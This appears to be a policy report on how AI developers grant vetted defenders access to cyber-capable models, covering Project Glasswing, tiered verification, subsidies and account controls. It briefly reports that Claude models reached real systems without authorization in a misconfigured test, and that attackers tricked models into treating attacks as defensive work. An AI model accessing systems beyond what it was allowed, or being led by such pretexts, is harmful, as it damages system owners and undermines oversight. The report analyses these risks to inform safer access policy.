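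Ranking by consequence still favors suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that there cannot be a Project Glasswing for sewers, and describes water utilities as fragmented and buying their technology from a small, recurring set of companies. A developer that ranks by reach alone would probably overlook these companies, because a maker of water-pressure controllers has few customers compared with Microsoft.

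### Project Glasswing's first members

The eleven launch partners that Anthropic named in April 2026 had very wide reach. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud services, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation cover the main operating systems. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Broadcom and NVIDIA make chips. JPMorganChase was the only bank. All are based in the United States, and none runs a hospital, a power grid or a water system.

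The 40 or more additional organizations may have filled some of these gaps, but Anthropic had not disclosed their names, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. Anthropic later said that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented in the first group.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, was also missing, although Ee and colleagues had listed it as a keystone defender. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported two weeks after the launch that CISA had no access, while the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing it. The NSA has both offensive and defensive missions, whereas CISA mainly helps others defend themselves, so CISA's absence probably did more to limit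 what smaller organizations could gain from the program.

Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, but it is unclear why the agency did not get access sooner. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were more limited than he would like. The agency got full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the White House had not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model.

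European governments were mostly outside the program too. Heise online reported that Politico had asked eight European cybersecurity authorities about Mythos Preview, and only Germany's had been in contact with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the German agency had learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. Britain's AISI had already run its own tests.

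The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* offers two explanations for the EU's exclusion. Washington opposed wider access because of security concerns. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, also suggested that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. AISI had a proven record, whereas the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity." If Law is right, institutions that already have access will find it easier to get more, because institutes build such a record by testing frontier models.

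OpenAI took advantage of the European Commission's lack of access to Mythos Preview. In May, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI was offering the Commission its latest model while Anthropic was still under pressure to share its own.

### The June expansion

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members from more than 15 countries on June 2. The group included organizations in sectors the first group had largely missed, and many were vendors whose code other organizations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That estimate combines reach with consequence, since it counts affected people as well as machines.

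Outsiders still could not examine most of the choices. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that Anthropic did not name the new members, though sources identified two of them, the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik. Hale (2026) reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that the telecommunications company BT was the first British firm to join publicly.

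Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to join Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, listed NATO as another new member.

Ten days later, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). At the end of June, the government let Anthropic offer the newer Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that only American organizations were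 eligible and that it was unclear which ones. Nationality temporarily mattered more than criticality or maturity in deciding who could get that model.

After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. A program that selects members one by one can reach only a small fraction of them.

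### OpenAI's broader admission

OpenAI's program instead started broad, with plans in April to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company said it wanted to reach legitimate defenders "large and small", including people who protect public services.

The organizations OpenAI named were mostly large. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 companies that had signed up, eight of them banks or other financial firms. Five of the 17 were also launch partners in Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. The list included no hospitals, utilities or public agencies. Smaller defenders may well have been among the thousands OpenAI did not name, but it published no breakdown by sector or country, so outsiders cannot tell how many.

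OpenAI considered applicants' sector as well as their identity for the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Vetted defenders had to be responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

Both companies have since tried to reach weaker organizations through suppliers, much as Ee and colleagues recommended. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI would let participating security vendors use GPT-5.5, with its trusted-access settings, in products and services for their customers. In August, Anthropic began working with vendors to put Mythos 5 into the tools that hospitals, utilities and financial companies already use. A hospital can receive a security alert or a suggested patch from such a tool without applying for access itself, but it has to be a customer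 of one of the chosen vendors.

### Credits and grants

Being admitted to a program does not help a defender who cannot afford to use the model. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing's members would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for every million it produced. Searching a large project can take many attempts, so the bill could be high for a volunteer or a small nonprofit.

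Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered financial help, mostly as credits for their own models. For comparison, the Internet Society Foundation (2026), a charity that funds work on the internet, awarded $3.85 million in December to 14 organizations that protect communities and critical internet infrastructure. The grants averaged $275,000.

| Funder | Amount | Form | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
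| Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $100 million | Model credits | Project Glasswing's members |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $2.5 million | Donation | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security groups, through the Linux Foundation |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $1.5 million | Donation | Apache Software Foundation |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $35 million | Model credits | Organizations that help secure open-source software |
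| OpenAI, by April 2026 | $10 million | Model credits | Teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities |
| Internet Society Foundation, December 2026 | $3.85 million | Grants | 14 organizations |

Credits pay for running a model, whereas a donation can also pay someone to check reports and write patches. Anthropic donated $4 million in April, equal to 4% of the credits it pledged at the same time. The company has since said that the main difficulty is verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, which makes the small share of cash harder to justify. It intends the $35 million fund to support patching as well as automated scanning, but that fund also consists of credits.

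Many of Glasswing's launch partners could have paid for Mythos Preview themselves, and Ee and colleagues expected such companies to adopt AI without much encouragement. OpenAI's first grants went to the specialist security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. These firms are not the poorest defenders, but they count as force multipliers because they examine software that many others use.

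### A model of subsidized defense

Subsidizing a few defenders could make sense if others follow their example. *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best move.

Their model has 100 attackers and 100 defenders. Each attacker either attacks or does nothing. Each defender chooses strong defense, which uses advanced AI tools and costs more, or weak defense, which relies on basic tools. The payoffs under attack are:

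- Defender: *pB − C − (1 − p)W*
- Attacker: *b(1 − p) − c*

Here *p* is the chance that the defense succeeds, *B* is the benefit of staying secure, *C* is the cost of the defense and *W* is the loss from a successful attack. For the attacker, *b* is the benefit of success and *c* is the cost of attacking. If nobody attacks, the defender gets *B − C* and the attacker gets nothing. With the values from the paper's main example, the formulas give the following payoffs.

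| Defender's choice | Defender's payoff if attacked | Defender's payoff if not attacked | Attacker's payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defense | 0.165 | 0.340 | −0.508 |
| Weak defense | 0.188 | 0.350 | 0.300 |

Each defender gets a slightly higher payoff from weak defense, whether or not an attack comes. But if all defenders choose weak defense, attackers gain by attacking, and each defender's payoff is 0.188. If all defenders chose strong defense, attackers would lose by attacking and would tend to stop, and each defender's payoff would be 0.340. In the simulations, the population moves toward weak defense and frequent attacks because strong defense takes more resources.

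Bashir and colleagues then add committed defenders, who always choose strong defense whatever the cost. They might represent government agencies or regulated companies. As few as three can persuade many others to adopt strong defense. But when the others follow payoffs closely, they drift back to weak defense because it is cheaper. In the main example, strong defense becomes fully stable without a subsidy only if all 100 defenders are committed.

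If a subsidy covers the committed defenders' costs, about six of them are enough. Strong defense costs 0.41, so subsidizing six defenders out of 100 raises its average payoff by about 0.025, just more than the 0.022 by which weak defense was ahead under attack. If weak defense were further ahead, more defenders would need the subsidy.

Bashir and colleagues generated 10,000 random games to check that the result did not depend on one set of values. They focused on games in which the attacker gains less from attacking a strong defender than a weak one. The averages were as follows.

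| Case | Strong defense | Attack attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No committed defenders | 58.3% | 39.3% | 13.4% |
| 6 committed, no subsidy | 80.6% | 37.5% | 10.8% |
| 6 committed, with subsidy | 99.8% | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| All 100 committed, no subsidy | 100% | 36.2% | 9.1% |

Six subsidized defenders reduced successful attacks by about 34%, compared with 19% for six unsubsidized ones. Attempts fell by about 8%, so most of the improvement came from more attacks failing. Results varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation about as large as the average rate of successful attacks.

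The paper's figures on welfare (the average payoff) are less encouraging. In the main example, defenders' welfare was 0.264 without committed defenders, 0.274 with ten of them, and 0.315 when those ten got a subsidy. The subsidy therefore added 0.041, which is exactly the cost of paying ten defenders 0.41 each, averaged over all 100 defenders. The calculation does not subtract this cost from anyone's payoff. Attackers' welfare hardly changed when the subsidy was added. In this example, the subsidy seems to have moved money to defenders without making them much safer than commitment alone did.

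The model's account of how the subsidy spreads strong defense is also questionable. Ordinary defenders in the model never receive the subsidy, but they copy strong defense because its average payoff includes the payoffs of subsidized defenders. A real company would have less reason to copy a competitor if it knew the competitor got its tools for free. It might still do so if the competitor's experience showed that the tools worked, or if the price later fell.

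Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers in their model are all alike and do not adapt, and that the model leaves out the budgets and rules of real subsidies. Real attackers could respond to a few well-defended companies by looking for weaker ones. The model's defenders are also interchangeable, and none supplies software to another, so the model cannot help a developer choose between a cloud company and a water utility. Any defender in the model can buy strong defense, whereas an access program turns some applicants away. The percentages come from invented payoffs and are not forecasts for programs such as Glasswing. The model's most useful lesson for a developer is that helping a few members may have little wider effect if strong defense stays too expensive for everyone else.

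### Public-interest users

Among people who run no critical system and buy few tokens, independent evaluators have the clearest claim to early access. When a company says its model is too dangerous to release, or safe enough to sell, outsiders need access to the model to check. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview served this purpose, and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing on security research policy, reported that CAISI had also signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release.

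Evaluators often need a version of the model with few restrictions, because safeguards can hide its capabilities. But a small team can do the work on simulated networks, so this adds little risk compared with giving the same version to hundreds of companies. Government institutes cannot be the only evaluators, because their governments may also want to use the model or restrict its export. In June, Anthropic listed safety testers among the groups it would prioritize next.

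Academics and independent researchers have fewer ways to get access. They can apply to OpenAI's program or to the lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, though Anthropic does not offer that tier on free Claude plans. OpenAI's grants favor teams that have already found and fixed flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure, so a graduate student with a good idea but no such record would find it hard to compete for them. The proof each program requires matters a great deal to applicants without a well-known employer.

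Researchers who study safeguards also risk losing their accounts, because they have to try to make a model misbehave, which can break the company's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also protect their accounts from suspension for the research, perhaps by letting universities or other trusted bodies approve participants. These commitments would help people test public models such as Claude Fable 5, but they would not give anyone access to a model that the company withholds, so they complement an access program rather than replace it.

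Open-source maintainers are hard to place in the ranking by criticality and maturity because a volunteer with no security staff may look after a library that millions of programs use. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argued that maintainers need such tools because they may soon face a wave of flaws found with AI. They can apply for access through Anthropic's Claude for Open Source program, and OpenAI had provided free security scanning to more than 1,000 projects by April. But scanning can add to maintainers' workload unless they also get help checking reports and installing fixes.

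Civil society groups rank low on both reach and consequence. A human rights organization may have few users and no infrastructure, even if a government's hackers are trying to read its messages. A frontier model would be of little use to a group with nobody to operate it. It would be better to give access to an organization that provides security help to many such groups, for the same reason that developers choose the suppliers of water utilities.

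Poorer countries benefit when a large company fixes software used worldwide. They get less help with software written locally for a tax office, a bank or a hospital, which might not be examined by anyone in the program. Anthropic estimates that most new members could expose more than 100 million people to harm, which also suggests that the program favors large markets. Fewer than 20 countries have that many people, so a national electricity company in any other country could not reach that number by serving only its own population. India has far more than 100 million people, and a small number of undisclosed organizations there were in Glasswing by June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic has said that it intends to expand the program's geographical reach much further.

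### Access and concentrated power

Another argument for wider access is that restricting access concentrates power. Whoever controls a model that can find and exploit flaws decides whose systems become safer first, and could gain an advantage over everyone else. In Europe, this argument is partly about sovereignty. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, told The Parliament Magazine that Europe cannot claim strategic autonomy if Washington decides which models it may see. Buterin also worried about small groups with opaque power. Wider access would reduce the advantage of the companies and agencies that get a model first, and more users could notice when a developer exaggerates its danger or its safety.

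Each organization added to an early-access program is another that a thief could break into or an insider could betray. A wider program might also strengthen attackers along with defenders, especially if it admits people the developer cannot check well. These risks are much smaller for products that return only patches and alerts, but such products give evaluators too little access to test the underlying model.

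Widening access also leaves the developer in control of who has it. New members may lose access if the developer or the developer's government changes the rules, as foreign users of Anthropic's newest models did in June 2026. Governments and researchers who want to be independent of the developer would need a say in the rules or a capable model of their own.

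## Checking who applicants are and what they will do

Once a developer knows what kinds of defenders it wants, it has to check whether each applicant is one of them. Vetting has to answer four questions:

- Is the applicant who they claim to be?
- Do they really do security work?
- Do they have permission to test the systems they will use the model on?
- Can they keep attackers from taking over their access?

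An applicant's identity, intentions and account security are largely independent. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, could have a valid passport and a real job and still attack a company that never hired them. An honest tester with a weak password could let a thief into their account.

### What the evidence can establish

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask individuals for a government-issued photo ID. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie, which makes a stolen passport harder to use. Organizations provide their legal name, address and business registration number. This evidence links the account to a person or company that the developer can ban and the police can look for. But even a genuine passport does not show what the applicant intends to do or who will use the account after approval.

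A developer can check whether an applicant's security work is real by looking at professional certificates, published research, reports from past tests and public credits for discovering flaws. These are evidence of skill and experience, which a capable attacker may also have. Someone with a real security job can also attack systems outside work.

Developers can't easily check in advance whether applicants have permission to test a system, because applicants rarely know every system they will test. Penetration testing firms regularly take on new clients, and red teams, which attack their own organizations to find weaknesses, move from one system to the next. Anthropic therefore asks red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. OpenAI limits members to systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Both rules rely on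 promises about future behavior, which the developer can check only by monitoring use after admission.

To check account security, a developer can ask applicants to attest to certain protections or test for them itself. Anthropic relies on attestation for background checks on staff, which it cannot see from outside, but its developer console keeps the program switched off until certain settings meet the requirements. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key and verifies the key's model when they register it.

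Even good answers to all four questions leave some risk. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and that it uses them alongside its other safeguards.

### Anthropic's three tiers

As of December 2026, every tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program includes the Mythos models from Mythos 5.1 onward. The tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards.

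| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
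| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

Applicants first verify their identity as an individual or a business. An owner or administrator submits a single application for an organization. Applicants then describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

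Defense Access requires little else. Applicants must accept the program's terms, and organizations must attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They must also attest that they replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, the second proof must be one that a fake login page cannot capture, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys.

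Red Team Access requires more documents, which depend on the type of applicant.

- An in-house red team provides evidence of its organization's security program, such as a recognized security certificate or a bug bounty program that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year. It also names its leader, gives its size and shows its skill through certificates, public work or a redacted test report.
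- A testing firm needs one recognized credential in its own name. It could be an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership in FIRST, an association of incident response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.
- A smaller firm without any of these must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two certified testers. It also needs evidence of client work from the past 12 months.
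- A government red team provides much the same evidence as an in-house team, but doesn't have to document a wider security program.

All of them must attest that they use company accounts and devices, control outgoing network traffic and run background checks.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as flight controls, power grids and transfers between banks. A team must show that it is authorized to test these systems and explain what work it cannot do in the Red Team tier. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most operators. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application in depth with the US government, but has not published what the government checks or whether the government can block an applicant. A grid operator outside the United States might hesitate to share its testing plans with Anthropic because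 the US government takes part in the review.

Applicants who ask for a higher tier but already qualify for a lower one get the lower one during the review. Anyone Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days.

These rules are much more open than Anthropic's policy in April, when only about 50 organizations could use Mythos Preview. An independent researcher with a photo ID and a convincing description of their work may now get a newer Mythos model within days, though with tighter limits than a red team gets.

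### OpenAI's individual and organizational routes

When OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individuals verified their identity on a website and companies applied through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for members willing to provide more evidence that they were defenders. It wanted to use objective criteria to decide who got access, and OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Axios.

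The program later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and since August it has had two tiers, Blue and Red. The table shows the main routes at the end of November.

| Route | Main checks | Models with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, individual | Photo ID, age of at least 18, paid plan, physical security key | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Blue, organization | Business verification and a review of suitability | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
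| Red, organization | Separate approval and single sign-on, which puts staff logins under company control | Blue's models, the GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 versions of Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Red with GPT-6 Cyber | Further approval and, by default, a list of permitted network addresses for software access | All of the above and GPT-6 Cyber |

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company first submits an intake form, and the identity-checking firm Persona then contacts it for a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable before approving it for Blue, Red or both. Administrators choose which employees or projects get access, and the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator turns them on. Someone in a team workspace who has only individual approval must still meet the individual requirements, including the security key.

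Both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organizations. OpenAI says a few individuals have Red access as an exception, but individuals cannot apply for it. This restriction matters a great deal for exploit work because, in August, Blue access gave individuals almost no extra help with it. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that Blue raised the general model's completion rate on OpenAI's test of advanced requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Blue may still help with the defensive work it is meant for.

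OpenAI also doesn't let individuals use versions of its strongest general models that refuse fewer requests. Astra was the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced features to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The two companies differ more in how they explain their decisions. Anthropic lists the documents that a red team or testing firm can use. OpenAI lists broad factors: identity and trust, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Judging applicants on that last factor involves some of the picking that Matin objected to. OpenAI's approach gives attackers less guidance about what to fake, but it also makes it harder for honest applicants to know what to send.

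OpenAI backs its checks with participant terms, under which a customer guarantees that its application is accurate and must report any material change. If the customer breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim, it must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on liability. These terms give an established company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but they do little to deter a front company with no assets. Separate terms for government users rule out offensive operations, even by agencies with legal authority to hack foreign targets.

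### A worked example of strictness

Any check will refuse some honest applicants and admit some malicious ones. The following example uses hypothetical numbers, not data from either company. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them malicious, and the developer can choose between two checks.

| | Looser check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants admitted | 9,405 (95%) | 6,930 (70%) |
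| Honest applicants refused | 495 | 2,970 |
| Malicious applicants admitted | 10 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Malicious applicants refused | 90 | 98 |

The stricter check keeps out 8 more attackers and refuses 2,475 more defenders, or about 309 defenders for each attacker. It is worth using if one attacker would do more harm with access than 309 defenders would prevent.

The choice of check should depend only on the difference that access makes to attackers and defenders, as in the test of added risk. If public models can already explain a piece of malware, an attacker gains little from a program that allows the same work, and the looser check is probably better. An attacker with a model that can break into power grids could do far more harm than most individual defenders could prevent, which favors the stricter check. So it makes sense to use different checks for different tiers.

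The trade-off also depends on how many applicants are malicious. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants were attackers, the stricter check would refuse 28 more defenders for each extra attacker it kept out, compared with more than 3,100 if only 10 were attackers. A developer doesn't know how many applicants are attackers, because it sees only the ones it catches.

For some capabilities, one attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. If each of the 100 malicious applicants independently has a 2% chance of passing the stricter check, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets in, so the check is much too weak for these capabilities. The developer could reduce the risk by inviting a small number of candidates. If it considered only 100 and one was malicious, the same check would have a 2% chance of admitting an attacker. The developer could also give outsiders the model's results without direct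 access to the model.

Letting applicants try again can reduce the number of defenders a strict check refuses. If everyone the stricter check refuses applies once more with the same chances as before, the number of defenders refused falls from 2,970 to 891, while the number of attackers admitted rises from 2 to about 4. This assumes that the errors have accidental causes, such as a blurry photo or a software fault. A second attempt does not help a researcher who still lacks a required certificate, and attackers can use their refusals to learn which documents work.

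### Honest applicants who get refused

A strict check refuses some kinds of honest applicants more than others. Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them, and both companies' rules bar them from applying for the offensive tiers, however good their record is. Anthropic's Defense tier covers confirming that a flaw is real, but developing exploits requires the Red Team tier. This boundary is awkward for bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and often need an exploit to prove them.

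Starting a company solves this only for some researchers. A consultant working alone cannot provide the two certified testers that Anthropic asks of smaller firms. The consultant's firm could instead qualify with a recent CVE credit in its own name, but many researchers' credits are in their own names or a former employer's.

Applicants from some countries face further difficulties. OpenAI does not approve applicants in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. Anthropic reviews applications faster when it can check the evidence in a public registry or on a certification body's website, and it warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A good testing firm may struggle to provide such evidence if its country has no searchable business register. Some accreditations on Anthropic's list are national, such as Britain's CHECK and the US government's FedRAMP.

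Other refusals seem to come from faulty verification. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described passing Persona's identity check and then getting a message that the account might be ineligible. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. A colleague on the same team got into OpenAI's program after trying several devices. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the program allowed no retries or appeals.

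The forum has other similar complaints. Alenezi's *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* describes repeated failures to verify the national ID and passport of an applicant who works as a certified bug bounty hunter. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* describes a user who lost access when a paid subscription lapsed and could not get through verification after subscribing again. These are one-sided accounts from people who chose to complain, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

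OpenAI has acknowledged one larger error. Five researchers told TechCrunch in August that they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical issue in its verification process, apologized and asked affected members to verify again. One affected member of more than a month reported in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that the new check found them ineligible. OpenAI has not explained the issue, so the new check may have wrongly refused this person, or the old one may have wrongly admitted them.

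OpenAI now lets some applicants try verification again, but its support staff still cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Explaining the checks could teach an attacker how to pass them. But a developer could let a human reviewer look at the full record and correct obvious mistakes without telling the applicant which signal caused the refusal. It could also tell applicants about problems that are safe to disclose, such as an unreadable document or an application from the wrong account.

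### Attackers who get in

Attackers have good reason to pose as defenders. teiss reports that in recent breaches involving AI, attackers tricked models into treating their requests as legitimate defensive work. Lying on an application would take the same trick further, because approval would reduce refusals on many later requests.

A front company can have a real address and registration number. Anthropic requires some firms to be at least a year old, which stops criminals from applying with a newly registered company, but a patient group can wait or buy an existing business. A CVE credit may be even easier to get for skilled attackers, who can find a minor flaw and report it responsibly. Anthropic does not guarantee approval to firms with these credentials, so its reviewers can still ask for other evidence. They would learn more from evidence that involves other people, such as confirmation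 from a client they reach using contact details on the client's own website.

Insiders are harder to detect because they can answer every question on the application honestly, since their identity and job are real and their employer has authority over the systems. Background checks may reveal past misconduct, but not a bribe or grievance that comes later. Anthropic also limits how many people have access. In the Red Team and Specialized tiers, only members of the team named in the application can join, and exceeding the user limit suspends access in all of the organization's workspaces. For illustration, if each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the model, a team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of including someone who misused it, and a team of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance.

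An attacker can also steal an honest member's account. OpenAI required its existing individual members to add a physical security key by October 1. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because OpenAI wants a passkey that cannot be copied from the device that holds it. SecurityBrief reports that members who do not comply return to default access. The requirement protects against remote theft of a password, but not against a member who hands over the key.

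### Firms with unvetted clients

A security firm can pass every check and still use the model for clients the developer hasn't checked. For example, a client might claim to own a competitor's website and ask the firm to test it. The firm then has to check that the client is authorized to request the test.

Anthropic approves only internal work by default and requires separate approval for each service or product that a firm offers. In a managed service, the firm's employees use Claude themselves and review the results before the customer receives them. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI likewise bans customer use under ordinary Daybreak access and sends security vendors to a separate partner program.

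Anthropic considers it much safer to give customers finished results than direct access to the model. This is convincing when the result is a patch to the customer's own code. But a penetration test report lists ways into a system, so it could help a customer who has no right to test that system. Anthropic asks managed services for documents on how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It does not ask for evidence of how they check their clients. Adding that would be sensible for services that test live systems.

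### The missing figures

Neither company publishes how many applications it has received, approved or refused in each tier, or how many decisions it has reversed. OpenAI's April figures of "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams were targets for the program's size. Anthropic's review times are also targets, and its only comment on actual delays is that high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Outsiders therefore cannot fill in the worked example's table with real numbers or tell which company checks applicants better.

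Developers could easily publish the number of applications and approvals, along with waiting times, by tier and country. These figures would show whether certain groups have unusual trouble getting in. Developers could just as easily publish the share of refused applicants who succeed on a second attempt, which would give a rough idea of how many refusals were mistakes. Wrongful admissions are harder to count because a successful attacker may never be caught. To estimate them, a developer could hire testers to apply with false companies and documents, then publish how many were admitted.

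### Accreditation by third parties

Both programs already rely on outside organizations for part of their vetting. Persona checks identities for OpenAI, and Anthropic accepts credentials from CREST, FIRST and several certification bodies. Developers could extend this with a shared accreditation, in which an independent body examines each defender once and every participating developer accepts the result. The researcher whom Anthropic approved and OpenAI refused might then have had to prove their work only once.

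Vouching by outside organizations would help most with applicants whom a US company finds hard to judge. A national cybersecurity agency or a university could vouch for people it knows, including some without certificates. Bug bounty platforms could confirm that a hunter has submitted valid reports and stayed within the permitted targets, which is better evidence of conduct than an exam. Anthropic already considers public bug bounty profiles as evidence, but these usually show successes and may leave out complaints.

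Most existing accreditations certify competence or the quality of an organization's procedures. An accreditor for these programs would also have to examine conduct and remove people quickly when it learned of misuse. Its fees could exclude the independent researchers the system was supposed to help. Because several programs would rely on the same decision, a front company that was wrongly approved could get into several at once, and a researcher who was wrongly refused could lose access to all of them.

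A developer could limit these risks by relying on an accreditor to verify applicants' identity and professional record, while doing its own checks on account security and permission to test particular systems. It could also let people without accreditation apply directly, so that no single outside body could exclude them. For the most dangerous tiers of access, outside approval should probably be only one piece of evidence, because an accreditor that certifies thousands of people for ordinary security work may not have examined them closely enough to trust them with the ability to attack a power grid.

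## Controlling use after admission

A developer vets an applicant once, but the access may last for months. In that time, someone can steal a member's login, an approved tester can leave the company, and an honest user can make a mistake. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported that some attempts to misuse the company's models had involved stolen business credentials. Such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring accounts for abnormal behavior.

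Even professional testers make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorization. The models were being tested without cybersecurity safeguards, and an outside organization's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet, an error that stricter vetting of the testers would not have fixed.

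### Looser safeguards and universal bans

Tiers limit how much a thief or a careless user can do with an approved account. Anthropic advises members to treat each tier like any other privileged access. Specialized Access should go only to the small group whose work is still blocked under the Red Team tier, and employees who do no security work should not be given any tier. Someone who steals a malware analyst's login would then get help analyzing malware but not attacking a power grid. The tiers change only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a stolen security account gives no extra help with biology.

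These controls create administrative work for defenders and interrupt their other work. An incident responder who unexpectedly needs to develop an exploit may have to find a colleague in a higher tier. Approved users can also get the ordinary safeguards by accident. For example, OpenAI applies them to GPT-6.1 Terra whenever a program's request omits the Daybreak setting, even if the project has approval.

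In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion and the other activities already mentioned, as well as physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last ban catches only attackers who state their purpose. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from September, also listed as prohibited ransomware, mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure, the servers through which an attacker directs hijacked machines.

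Universal bans limit the damage a corrupt insider can do, and most defenders lose little from them. Red teams imitate criminals and often run command-and-control servers in authorized exercises, so a ban on these servers makes their work somewhat less realistic. Anthropic's October list of bans does not mention the servers, and the Red Team tier allows users to develop offensive tools, so the company may have relaxed this ban for approved teams.

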